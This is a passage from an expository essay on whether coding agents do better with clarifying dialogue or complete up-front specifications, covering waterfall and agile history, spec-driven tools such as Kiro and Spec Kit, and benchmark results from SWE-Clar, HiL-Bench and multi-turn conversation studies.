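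Thirty-one years later, 17 software developers took the opposite emphasis in the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001). They valued "working software over comprehensive documentation" and "responding to change over following a plan", while granting that documents and plans also have value. The manifesto's principles, which the Project Management Institute (PMI) reprints, include delivering working software frequently and welcoming new requirements even late in a project.

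### What late mistakes cost

The main argument for settling requirements early is that mistakes in them get more expensive to fix the later they are found. One wrong sentence can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that repeat the mistake. The engineer Barry Boehm drew the best-known version of this cost curve in a 1981 book, using data from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, McConnell (2001) wrote that the highest published ratio he had seen was 50 to 200 times, for requirements mistakes that reached customers. Boehm later qualified his figure. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), he and Victor Basili wrote that the factor is "often" 100, but nearer five for small, noncritical systems.

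There is less evidence for the curve than its fame suggests. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, and that the original data points were no longer available. One report on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

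Menzies and colleagues then looked at 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. For mistakes that entered with the requirements, the times per fix were:

| Stage at which the team fixed the mistake | Median time | One in ten took longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 min | 42 min |
| Design review | 10 min | 34 min |
| Code inspection | 13 min | 45 min |
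| Testing of single units | 10 min | 40 min |
| Integration testing | 33 min | 95 min |
| Testing of the whole system | 24 min | 126 min |

The times varied so much that none of these stages differed significantly from the others. Still, the last two rows are two to three times as high as the first, so the data are stronger evidence against a hundredfold rise during development than for delay having no effect. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and all used the same management method, with regular reviews. Most importantly, the data don't cover anything after delivery.

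Most of the increase may come at delivery. For the sales report, a wrong reading cost 24 times as much after the email was sent as it did in the draft. An agent that is only drafting therefore has less reason to settle everything before it starts than Boehm's curve implies.

### What nobody can write down at the start

Suppose the manager now wants a program that produces the sales report every quarter. A complete specification would save money if someone could write it, but Parnas and Clements's *A Rational Design Process* (1986) gives seven reasons why no software project starts from one. The people who commission a system don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the developers everything they do know. Developers learn many facts only while building the system, and some of those facts invalidate the design. Even with all the facts, nobody could keep every detail in mind. Circumstances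 change. People make mistakes, bring favourite ideas from earlier projects, and reuse old software that doesn't quite fit.

Clarifying questions deal with some of these problems much better than others:

| Why the request changes later | A question before building | An early working version |
|---|---|---|
| The developer misread it | Prevents the mistake, if the developer sees both readings | Reveals the mistake, if it shows |
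| The manager knew something and left it out | Brings it out, if the developer thinks of the topic | May remind the manager |
| The manager had not decided | Forces a decision, perhaps a hasty one | Gives the manager something to judge |
| Building reveals a new fact, such as missing refund records | Comes too early | Reveals it |
| The company changes its fiscal year | Can't settle it | Can't prevent it, but leaves less to redo |

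Parnas and Clements still recommended that developers write requirements down. They proposed "faking" a rational process by producing the documents that an ideal process would have produced and correcting them as the team learns more. A good requirements document marks where information is missing and lists the parts that are likely to change. Without one, people ask the same questions repeatedly and get inconsistent answers. The same problem can arise in dialogue with an agent. If the manager says "fiscal" on Monday and the agent doesn't record it, another agent may ask again on Thursday, or guess.

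They also thought that users are rarely equipped to write such a document, so they proposed that developers draft it and users review it. Tools for coding agents now work in roughly the same way.

### Changed requirements and misread ones

In June, the manager complains that the program uses calendar quarters. If the company switched to fiscal reporting in May, the program was right when the developer wrote it, but if the manager meant fiscal quarters all along, it was wrong from the start. The complaint may sound the same either way, and a team may record both cases as a changed requirement.

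An online note, *Changing requirements conflate genuine change with disambiguation failure*, separates the two and draws a useful conclusion: short iterations would be worthwhile even if nobody ever changed their mind. Each delivery gives the customer a chance to catch a misreading before the team builds more on top of it. Suppose that deliveries are a time $T$ apart, that a misreading is equally likely to enter at any point between two of them, and that the customer spots it at each delivery with probability $d$. On average, the team then works with the misreading for

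$$T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If the team delivers every two weeks and the customer always notices mistakes, a mistake goes unnoticed for one week on average. If the customer has only a one-in-four chance of noticing it at each delivery, the average is seven weeks. With a single delivery after a year, the average is 26 weeks, even if the customer misses nothing.

When someone really changes their mind, the team has made no mistake that an earlier delivery could have caught, but short iterations let it take up the new request in the next cycle and leave it with less detailed planning to throw away. A clarifying question can prevent a misreading altogether, which is better than catching it after a week, but it can't do much about a change of mind that hasn't happened yet. The value of asking therefore depends a good deal on how often misreadings and changes of mind each occur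 in real projects, which the note leaves open.

### A long interview is closer to waterfall

An agent that asks the manager forty questions, writes the answers into a document and then works from it for a day is following the order of work in Royce's diagram, apart from how it gathers requirements. All the information came from dialogue, but the manager has not reacted to anything the agent built. If the agent instead asks no questions, and the manager looks at a first version after ten minutes, writes a correction and repeats this six times, the process is much closer to agile.

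Dialogue differs from a specification in how the person supplies information, while agile differs from waterfall in whether the person sees something working before supplying the rest. Experiments on clarifying questions mostly test the first difference. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' study, four answers about inputs and outputs raised GPT-4o mini's pass rate, but the user gave them without trying out a program. SWE-Clar, a test for coding agents, compares asking questions before coding with asking them during it, but an agent can ask partway through its work without having anything working to show the user.

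An experiment from 1982 comes closer to testing the second difference. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) describes how seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the same program for estimating software costs in ten weeks. Four teams wrote a requirements specification and a design specification first. The other three had to build and try out a prototype by the halfway point. The prototyping teams' programs performed about as well overall, with about 40% less code and 45% less effort. The researchers rated these programs easier to learn and use, but somewhat lower on functionality and robustness. The specifying teams had more coherent designs and less trouble fitting the parts together.

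The formulas for the program came from a published book, so the user interface was the main thing left open, and that is also where the prototypes helped. An experiment with seven student teams can't settle the matter, and the experimenters gave the ratings themselves. In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues repeated the task with two teams in Denmark that could mix both methods, starting each cycle with whatever seemed riskiest. Their results were at least as good as those of the specialised teams, though the students in Denmark had better equipment and fewer other courses.

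### Specifications for coding agents

Since 2025, many programmers have gone back to writing specifications first, this time for coding agents. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three versions of this practice. In the simplest, "spec-first", the developer writes a specification for one task and may discard it afterwards. In "spec-anchored" development, the team keeps the document and updates it whenever the feature changes. In "spec-as-source" development, people edit only the specification, and an agent regenerates the code from it.

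Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), leads the developer through a fixed order of work, which Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* (2026) sets out:

1. The developer describes a feature in a few sentences, and Kiro expands this into a requirements document, including unusual cases and errors.
2. The developer corrects the document and approves it.
3. Kiro writes a design that covers the parts of the system, the data and the testing, and the developer reviews that too.
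4. Kiro divides the design into tasks.
5. The agent carries out the tasks one at a time or all together.

The requirements follow the pattern "When this happens, the system shall do that". This pattern fixes only the grammar, although Kiro's documentation describes it as unambiguous. For example, "When a quarter ends, the system shall email the sales report to the team" fits the pattern but leaves open which quarters and which team are meant.

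In May 2026, Kiro added an optional check for such gaps between the second and third steps. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains the method with the requirement that a system should "remove the record". A language model translates the sentence into formal logic several times, and a reasoning program groups the translations that would behave identically in every situation. Some erase the record, while others only hide it from users. Kiro measures the disagreement as entropy, which is 0.97 bits if six of ten translations erase the record and four hide it. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero and Kiro accepts the reading. If a few readings dominate, Kiro asks the user to choose between the top two. If the translations scatter widely, it discards them all, and the sentence needs rewriting.

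Like ClarifyGPT, this method misses any wrong assumption that all the samples share. It can also produce needless questions about impossible situations, such as refunding the same payment twice, because the model may have no information ruling them out. Kiro's developers write that only the user knows what they meant, but they also let the user hand the choice to a language model, whose answer is another guess that the document records as a decision.

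Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub, works with many agents and follows nearly the same order: specification, plan, tasks, implementation. Its clarification command, *speckit-clarify*, has the agent look for gaps in the specification, ask up to five questions and write the answers into the document. The agent is supposed to finish this before planning starts. If the user wants to skip it, the agent must warn them, in line with Boehm's argument, that the risk of rework goes up.

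Other developers have moved the questions even earlier. Siddiqi (2026), in *Get grilled before you write the spec*, reports on about 300 specifications and now prefers "grill-me", a set of instructions that has the agent interview the user before anyone writes a specification. Siddiqi finds that this leads to less bloat than an open-ended conversation. This is one developer's experience, without measurements, but it makes sense that a document containing only the user's decisions would be shorter than one a model has filled with plausible requirements.

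### Living documents or more to read

Although all of these questions come before any code, Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* (2026) that the process isn't waterfall. This way of working, Brooker writes, "isn’t about pulling designs up-front, it’s about pulling designs up", from code into plain language. Brooker recommends starting with part of the specification, seeing what the agent builds, and then revising the specification instead of the code. Brooker's earlier essay, *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* (2025), compares this to the way developers have always worked with customers. Someone asks for a daily average, the developer asks whether they want the mean or the median, and the program gradually takes shape.

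Böckeler, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried the tools in September 2025 and had a different experience. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive documents for a medium-sized feature that she never finished the feature, and she thought she could have built it in the same time with ordinary AI assistance. The agent also didn't always follow the documents. It once mistook a description of existing code for a request for new code and created duplicates. With Tessl, a third tool, the same specification produced different programs on different runs, and she had to make it more and more specific to get repeatable results.

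She also doubted that these were really living documents. Spec Kit opened a new branch of the project for every specification, which suggests that each one lasts only as long as the change it describes. According to Kiro's documentation, going back to edit the requirements is "expected", and the tool then updates the design and tasks to match. This makes iteration possible, but a developer who is tired of reading may approve everything and never return. Brooker describes how a careful team would use a specification, while Böckeler describes what happened when an experienced developer followed the tools' procedure. Neither offers measurements, and Brooker works for the company that sells Kiro.

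The tools have since changed in line with some of the criticism, perhaps because of it. Sharma explains in *New spec types* that Kiro added other starting points because many users already had a design or just wanted to fix a bug. According to Kiro's *Specs* (2026), a bug specification now records what the program does, what it should do and what must stay the same. Kiro also has a quick mode that writes all three documents without asking for approval. This gives the user less to read, but it removes the main point at which they could have noticed a misunderstanding. In a 2026 Thoughtworks podcast, Böckeler still found that a "spec" could be anything from an elaborate prompt to 50 files, and thought the workflow mattered more than the document.

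### When a prototype takes minutes

Royce's pilot took a third of the project's time, and the Los Angeles students had half of their ten weeks to produce a prototype. When prototypes took that long, it made sense to find out as much as possible by talking first. If an agent can build a rough version of the sales program in ten minutes, the manager can see it before answering any questions and see a second version later that day. Like a draft of the report, a quick prototype helps most with wishes that the manager hasn't formed yet.

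A prototype helps much less with "remove the record", because the customer disappears from the list whether the program erases the record or hides it. The difference shows only when an auditor asks for the record, so it works better to ask the manager which of the two they want. The agent should show the manager the layout and ask about deletion, access and anything else the layout doesn't show.

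Writing code quickly also doesn't make every mistake easy to fix. Rebuilding the program with the other kind of deletion may take minutes, but it won't bring back records that the first version erased. As agents improve, software gets easier to rewrite, but lost data and mistaken emails do as much harm as before. The case for asking early therefore depends increasingly on what the program will do once it is running.

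Faster building can even let a misreading spread further. Brooker reports that the teams with the largest gains let agents work from a specification for long periods without a person checking each step. An agent that runs overnight may build as much as a team once built between two deliveries, and the manager sees none of it until morning. In the formula for misreadings, $T$ then has to measure the work done between checks instead of the number of days. Throwing away a night's work may matter little if the agent can redo it the next night, but the manager still has to find the mistake in a much larger program.

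## Experiments that compare dialogue with complete specifications

The most direct way to compare dialogue with a complete specification is to give an agent the same task under three conditions. For the sales report, the agent would get only the manager's one sentence in the first condition, the same sentence and the chance to question the manager in the second, and a page specifying the quarters, the refunds, the format and the mailing list in the third. The researchers would then apply the same checks to all three reports.

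The first condition shows how far guessing gets, and the third shows how well the agent works when nothing is missing. If $s$ stands for the success rate, the share of the difference that questions recover is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{questions}} - s_{\text{incomplete}}}{s_{\text{complete}} - s_{\text{incomplete}}}.$$

A value of 0 means asking made no difference, and 1 means it worked as well as the complete document. The 89% that Vijayvargiya and colleagues reported for Claude Sonnet 4 is the second result divided by the third, so it also counts faults the agent could have fixed by guessing.

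### Paid jobs with missing requirements

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each client had paid at least $4,000. The jobs called for new software, and the files that agents started from met none of the requirements. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to extract the requirements that mattered for delivery, about five per job, from each original request and the messages between client and freelancer. Two industry reviewers checked that the requirements, questions and tests agreed with one another.

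The main experiment is the second of the three conditions:

1. The coding agent reads an incomplete request and the supplied files, then questions a client agent that has the complete requirements. It can ask as much as it likes but can't build anything yet.
2. A supervisor agent checks each draft reply against the requirements. It sends back replies that are wrong, that leave out something the question asked for, or that reveal unrelated requirements. The coding agent sees only approved replies.
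3. The coding agent ends the conversation and builds the program without further help. It passes the task only if the program passes every test.
4. A separate copy of the agent, which has seen the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants. Its answers never reach the copy that builds the program.

The results for nine models were:

| Model | Tasks passed | Requirements met | Cost per task |
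|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 88.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87.2% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 86.7% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84.4% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 85.9% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82.4% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82.2% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 82.7% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 77.8% | $0.10 |

With 100 tasks, each pass rate could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models with similar rates is uncertain. The models that passed more tasks also tended to give better answers in the fourth step. Even when the client had stated a requirement in full, the models answered the question about it wrongly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases.

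Li and colleagues ran all three conditions with only the two cheapest models:

| | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Questions recovered 62% of the difference in tasks passed for Luna and 52% for Flash, and 81% and 76% of the difference in individual requirements met. The requirement figures are higher because missing one requirement is enough to fail a task. They are the better guide for a client who can use a program with one mistake in it, and dialogue does fairly well by that measure.

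Providing the complete requirements also helped at least as much as using a better model. Luna passed 75% of the tasks with the complete requirements, while GPT-6 Astra, at about fifty times the cost, passed 67% by asking questions. That difference is within the margin of error, and nobody has measured how well Astra would do with the complete requirements.

### Why the agents stopped too early

The agents could have kept asking questions, but when they stopped, the client had fully stated only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents met many more of the missing requirements than that. They could get some from the supplied files or a partial answer, and others from general knowledge of how such programs work, since Luna met more than a third of the missing requirements without asking anything. But the pass rates with complete requirements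 show that the remaining guesses were often wrong.

The client's instructions account for some of the shortfall. The client agent answers focused questions in full, but when the coding agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part to discuss first. Without this rule, a single question could make the second condition equivalent to the third. A human client asked "Is there anything else I should know?" might well mention the refund rule, so the experiment probably understates what dialogue with a talkative client can achieve.

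Li and colleagues had to extract the complete requirements from the conversations because the clients' original requests left so much out. In conversations where requirements came up after the first request, an average of 69% of those later requirements appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. The third condition therefore shows what an agent can do with a written summary of a long conversation between two people, but not that the client could have written that document on the first day.

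### Asking first or asking throughout

Li and colleagues also let Luna and Flash alternate between asking and coding on the same 100 tasks. Both did much worse than when they asked all their questions before coding. Luna passed 26% of the tasks, down from 49%, and Flash passed 13%, down from 39%. Luna passed 30 tasks only when it asked everything first, and seven only when it could alternate. For Flash, the numbers were 29 and three.

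The researchers suggest that each new answer may have changed the agent's understanding, until the agent could no longer tell its current requirements from assumptions it had already dropped. This hypothesis fits another result, that the agents that asked throughout were also worse at explaining what the client wanted. Luna's score for those explanations fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, and Flash's from 73.2% to 50.9%.

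The agents may also have learned less from the client. An agent that can't build anything yet has little to do except read the files and ask questions. Once it can write code, it may start on its first guess, as most models do unless someone stops them. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations, and it covers only two small models. The client also never saw the unfinished program, so the comparison doesn't test agile development.

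### When questions nearly match the full report

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, got a very different result with shortened reports of software faults. They used a version of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 problems from *Ambig-SWE*, with important details removed. A single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 61.2% of the faults when it could ask questions, and a system of two agents fixed 69.4%. An agent with the full report fixed 70.8%, according to a note posted with the paper. The difference between the last two results is seven faults out of 500, too few to show that either system is better.

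*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the paper's June revision, describes how the two agents divide the work. The main agent explores the project and edits the code, while an "intent agent" follows what it has done so far and looks for missing information. The summary gives 54.8% for an agent that can't ask, and a slightly lower 70.4% for the full report. Using the original figure for the full report, the questions recovered

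$$\frac{69.4 - 54.8}{70.8 - 54.8} \approx 91\%$$

of the difference for the two agents and 40% for the single agent.

SWE-Clar's 62% and 52% lie between these figures, so the results conflict less than they seem to. One reason for the near-parity in the fault experiment is that the missing information had lowered the success rate less. An agent with a shortened fault report and no chance to ask questions still fixed more than half of the faults, while an agent with an Upwork client's first request passed about one task in twenty. Recovering half of the difference would leave the agent eight points below the full report in the fault experiment, but more than 30 points short in SWE-Clar.

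The agent can also fill many gaps in a fault report by reading the existing code, which shows how the program behaves, what its functions are called and how the developers usually handle errors. An agent writing a new program for a freelance client has no such code to consult, so it can't find out by searching which cancelled bookings qualify for a refund. A model may also remember the fix for a fault, and then it doesn't need the missing detail. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) avoided SWE-bench Verified when they designed a similar test because leading models had memorised many of its problems.

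But the single agent and the pair used the same model and faced the same faults, so neither the code nor memory explains why the single agent recovered 40% and the pair 91%. The difference comes from how the system organised its questions. An agent writing code has to notice its own assumptions as it works, while a second agent can read the work only to look for them. SWE-Clar gets part of this benefit by making the agent finish its questions before it builds anything.

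Sonnet 4.5 also seems to have chosen well when to ask. As part of the pair, it asked about 69% of the faults and averaged three questions on each of those. It fixed 76.9% of the faults it didn't ask about, compared with 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask, so it lost almost nothing by not asking about them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, asked about 87% of the faults and averaged 8.7 questions, but reached the same 69.4% overall.

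The two agents asked 42% of their questions early in the work and 43% in the middle, so asking during the work doesn't always do harm. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already built on its guesses. But the pair's advantage may not carry over to other tasks. Fang and colleagues tested the same method on short programming tasks and write that it often fails to ask necessary questions.

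### Gaps that appear only during the work

*LHAW* applies the three conditions to a wider range of long tasks, using 285 altered versions of tasks from three existing collections. In one collection, agents have to choose among many software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of these tasks without the missing information, 78% when it could ask and 100% with the original instructions, so asking questions recovered 58% of the difference between the lowest and highest rates. The 100% is partly due to how the tasks were selected, because the researchers kept only those that Opus 4.5 and two other models had already solved.

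Models differed widely in how often they asked questions when they could. On altered software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%, although it had reached 96% with the original instructions. These figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which favors guessing. An agent that picks the right one of two readings half the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time, but a manager who wants a single report would get the right one only half the time.

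The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, about two-thirds of the improvement with fewer than half as many questions. *LHAW* assigns no value to the user's time, so the experiment can't show whether the extra improvement justified the extra questions.

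Trinh and colleagues made guessing nearly useless in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit for "quick". The researchers kept a task only if models almost always failed it without help and at least one model could usually complete it once all the gaps were filled. The agent can question a language model, which provides the missing detail if the question targets a gap and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant.

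The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database tasks: all details given | Database tasks: had to ask | Software tasks: all details given | Software tasks: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
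| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The same details were available either way, so the drop measures how badly the agents chose their questions and how little of the missing information they obtained. The drop is steep partly because a task fails if even one gap remains. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If a task has four gaps and the agent asks about each one independently with that probability, it asks about all four in $0.61^4 \approx 14\%$ of attempts. It would do so in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% it achieved.

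Many of these gaps can't be seen from the request alone. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the description of the database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. For example, an agent has to open the database and see seven similar rating columns before it can ask which one counts as the overall rating. This is compatible with SWE-Clar's finding that asking before coding is better, because agents in that study could inspect all the supplied files before they finished asking.

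### Feedback while the agent works

In the experiments so far, the user speaks only when the agent asks, but developers who work with coding agents often start with a short, vague request and correct the result as it takes shape. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *SWE-INTERACT* with 75 demanding software tasks. Their simulated user starts with a brief overview, inspects the agent's files after each message, criticises what it finds and adds the remaining requirements one at a time. They modelled it on the most common type of user in a large collection of real sessions, whom they call the "Expert Nitpicker".

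Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when it worked with this user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Opus also needed about three times as many steps with the dialogue, and the average cost of a task rose from $5.09 to $11.80. The experiment has no condition in which the agent gets only the vague request, so it doesn't measure how much the conversation helped.

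A more accommodating user, who supplied the requirements on request, made only a modest difference. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29.3%, still far below their results with a complete specification. Part of the drop came from the experiment itself. In an analysis of 287 failed attempts, about 12% of the causes identified were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which an agent could have met only by luck.

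Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 tasks from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They started with 11,260 recorded sessions, but fewer than 1% had a clear goal, recoverable code and a checkable result. A simulated user with the original developer's aims normally stays silent, but speaks when the agent being tested reaches a point similar to one where the developer stepped in, for example because the agent has gone off course.

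SWE-Together counts these corrections separately from the quality of the final code. Two agents may deliver equally good programs even though one needed a single reminder and the other ten. Stronger agents generally solved more tasks and needed fewer corrections. SWE-Together doesn't compare dialogue with complete specifications, but its count of corrections comes closer than a pass rate to measuring how much work dialogue leaves to the user.

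### Users who know every answer

All of these experiments use a simulated user, which has the missing requirements and answers at once. It doesn't lose patience, however many questions it gets. It can also easily answer questions that stump the manager, such as whether refunds count, because the researchers settled the answers beforehand. In SWE-Clar the requirements stay fixed throughout, so the simulated user can't change its mind after hearing its own answer.

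Even so, the simulated client made mistakes. The supervisor agent in SWE-Clar reviewed the replies to 4,418 questions and sent back 561 replies for revision. The revision turned a wrong answer into a right one in 46% of those cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 2.9%. Human clients have no supervisor to correct their replies before the freelancer reads them, and they rarely have the complete requirements to consult.

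Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how far simulated users differ from people. They recruited 451 participants to play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start, expressed little real uncertainty and adapted to the agent's mistakes without complaint, whereas people objected. The agent succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people.

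The best model scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 scale of how closely simulated users match human behaviour and judgements, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, so this gap may not close as models improve.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the customers changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. A difference of that size would obscure the 1.4-point gap between the two-agent system and the full report in *Ask or Assume?*, but not the 26-point gap between questions and complete requirements for Luna.

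These studies concern customer service, and developers may behave differently from people changing a flight. The choice of user seems to matter in programming too. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions and found that which of five models did best depended on how the users had stated and developed their wishes. A model that does well with users who write detailed requests may therefore do poorly with users who write one line and then complain about the result.

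### The price of the complete document

In the third condition, the agent receives a complete specification. In SWE-Clar, GPT-6 Astra and the reviewers compiled it. The other experiments mostly started with complete tasks and removed information from them. None of these experiments measured how long the person with the task would need to write the specification, or how long a human would take to answer the agent's questions. They can show how much complete requirements improve the result, but not whether the improvement is worth the effort.

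A client can roughly estimate how much effort to put into writing complete requirements. Suppose a working program is worth $4,000 to the client, the minimum payment for the SWE-Clar jobs, and a program that fails any test is worth nothing. Luna's chance of success was 26 percentage points higher with complete requirements than with asking questions, so complete requirements would be worth $0.26 \times 4{,}000 = \$1{,}040$ more. Writing them would be the better choice if it took less than $1,040 of extra effort. A client who would need two weeks of meetings to find out what the company wants should probably answer the agent's questions instead.

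For the software faults, the full report scored only 1.4 points higher than the two-agent system. If a fix is worth $500, the full report is worth $7 more than the conversation, which pays for a few minutes of a developer's time. A developer who already has the error message on the screen should paste it in, but spending an hour to reconstruct the rest would hardly be worthwhile.

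## What is lost when information arrives late or in pieces

Unlike in Twenty Questions, how useful a fact is to a language model depends on whether it comes alone or with others, and on when it comes. If a manager gives an agent the facts for a sales report by answering four questions, the agent may do worse than if the manager had put the same facts in one paragraph. If an answer arrives when the report is half built, some of the work is already wrong.

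### The same instruction in pieces

Laban and colleagues measured the first of these losses in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split each of 600 instructions into pieces, the first stating the goal and each later one adding a detail. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing short programs, database queries, commands to other software, table captions and document summaries, and solving school maths problems.

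In one of the maths problems, a boy called Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. When the problem is given in pieces, the first piece is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. The next pieces add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour and that he wants 60. At that point the answer appears to be three hours. The last piece adds the melting, which changes the answer to five hours because Jay loses eight of every 20 snowballs he makes.

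Fifteen models received the instructions in three forms: the original wording, a single message listing all the pieces, and a conversation with one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models kept 95% of their original performance with the list, but their scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. The list contains the same pieces as the conversation, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the others. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause a drop.

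The simulated user revealed the next detail after each reply, whether the model had asked for it or guessed, and nobody had told the models that more details were coming. The experiment therefore measures what is lost when information arrives in pieces. This is only part of what happens when an agent asks questions, because an agent that asks knows something is missing and may wait for the reply before answering.

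Some tasks can be split without loss. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document two sentences at a time, the scores stayed about the same, because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones. In the snowball problem, though, the last detail changes the whole answer. In the sales report, the manager can name the mailing list at any point without affecting the figures, but "use fiscal quarters" changes every total.

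### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. They measured ability as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction came in pieces, most of the models could still do most of the tasks, but ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

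The contrast is partly a result of the scoring method. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and a model that solves such a problem seven times out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0. It therefore gets the highest possible score for ability and the lowest possible for reliability. Still, the result is a good reason to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong, since the next attempt may well succeed.

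Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. With the randomness setting at zero for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points when the instruction arrived in pieces, compared with three points when it arrived whole. Even at that setting, models don't always produce identical text, and a different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

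Much of the loss seems to come from early guesses. In the programming and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since models may guess early on different problems from the ones on which they wait. The answers also suggest that models patch their early attempts instead of starting over, because even the correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces.

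An obvious remedy is to repeat what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on four of the tasks, with these average scores:

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
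| One piece per turn, then all of them restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything in a final message closed about half of the gap. That message contained every detail the model needed, as the single list did, but GPT-4o-mini still scored 18 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The only difference was the earlier conversation, so having it in view lowers the score even when the model no longer needs anything from it.

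### Why the old conversation gets in the way

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misread what the user means by each message. Suppose an agent shows the manager a draft that uses calendar quarters, and the manager replies "Deduct refunds". The agent may take this as approval of the quarters, although the manager just hasn't mentioned them yet. The simulated user in these tests also adds details without objecting to wrong guesses.

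Their remedy is a second model, which they call a mediator. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant works from that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model derived from a few failed conversations and the complete instructions that had succeeded for the same tasks. On four tasks, the average scores were:

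| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | Rewritten by the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning version) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

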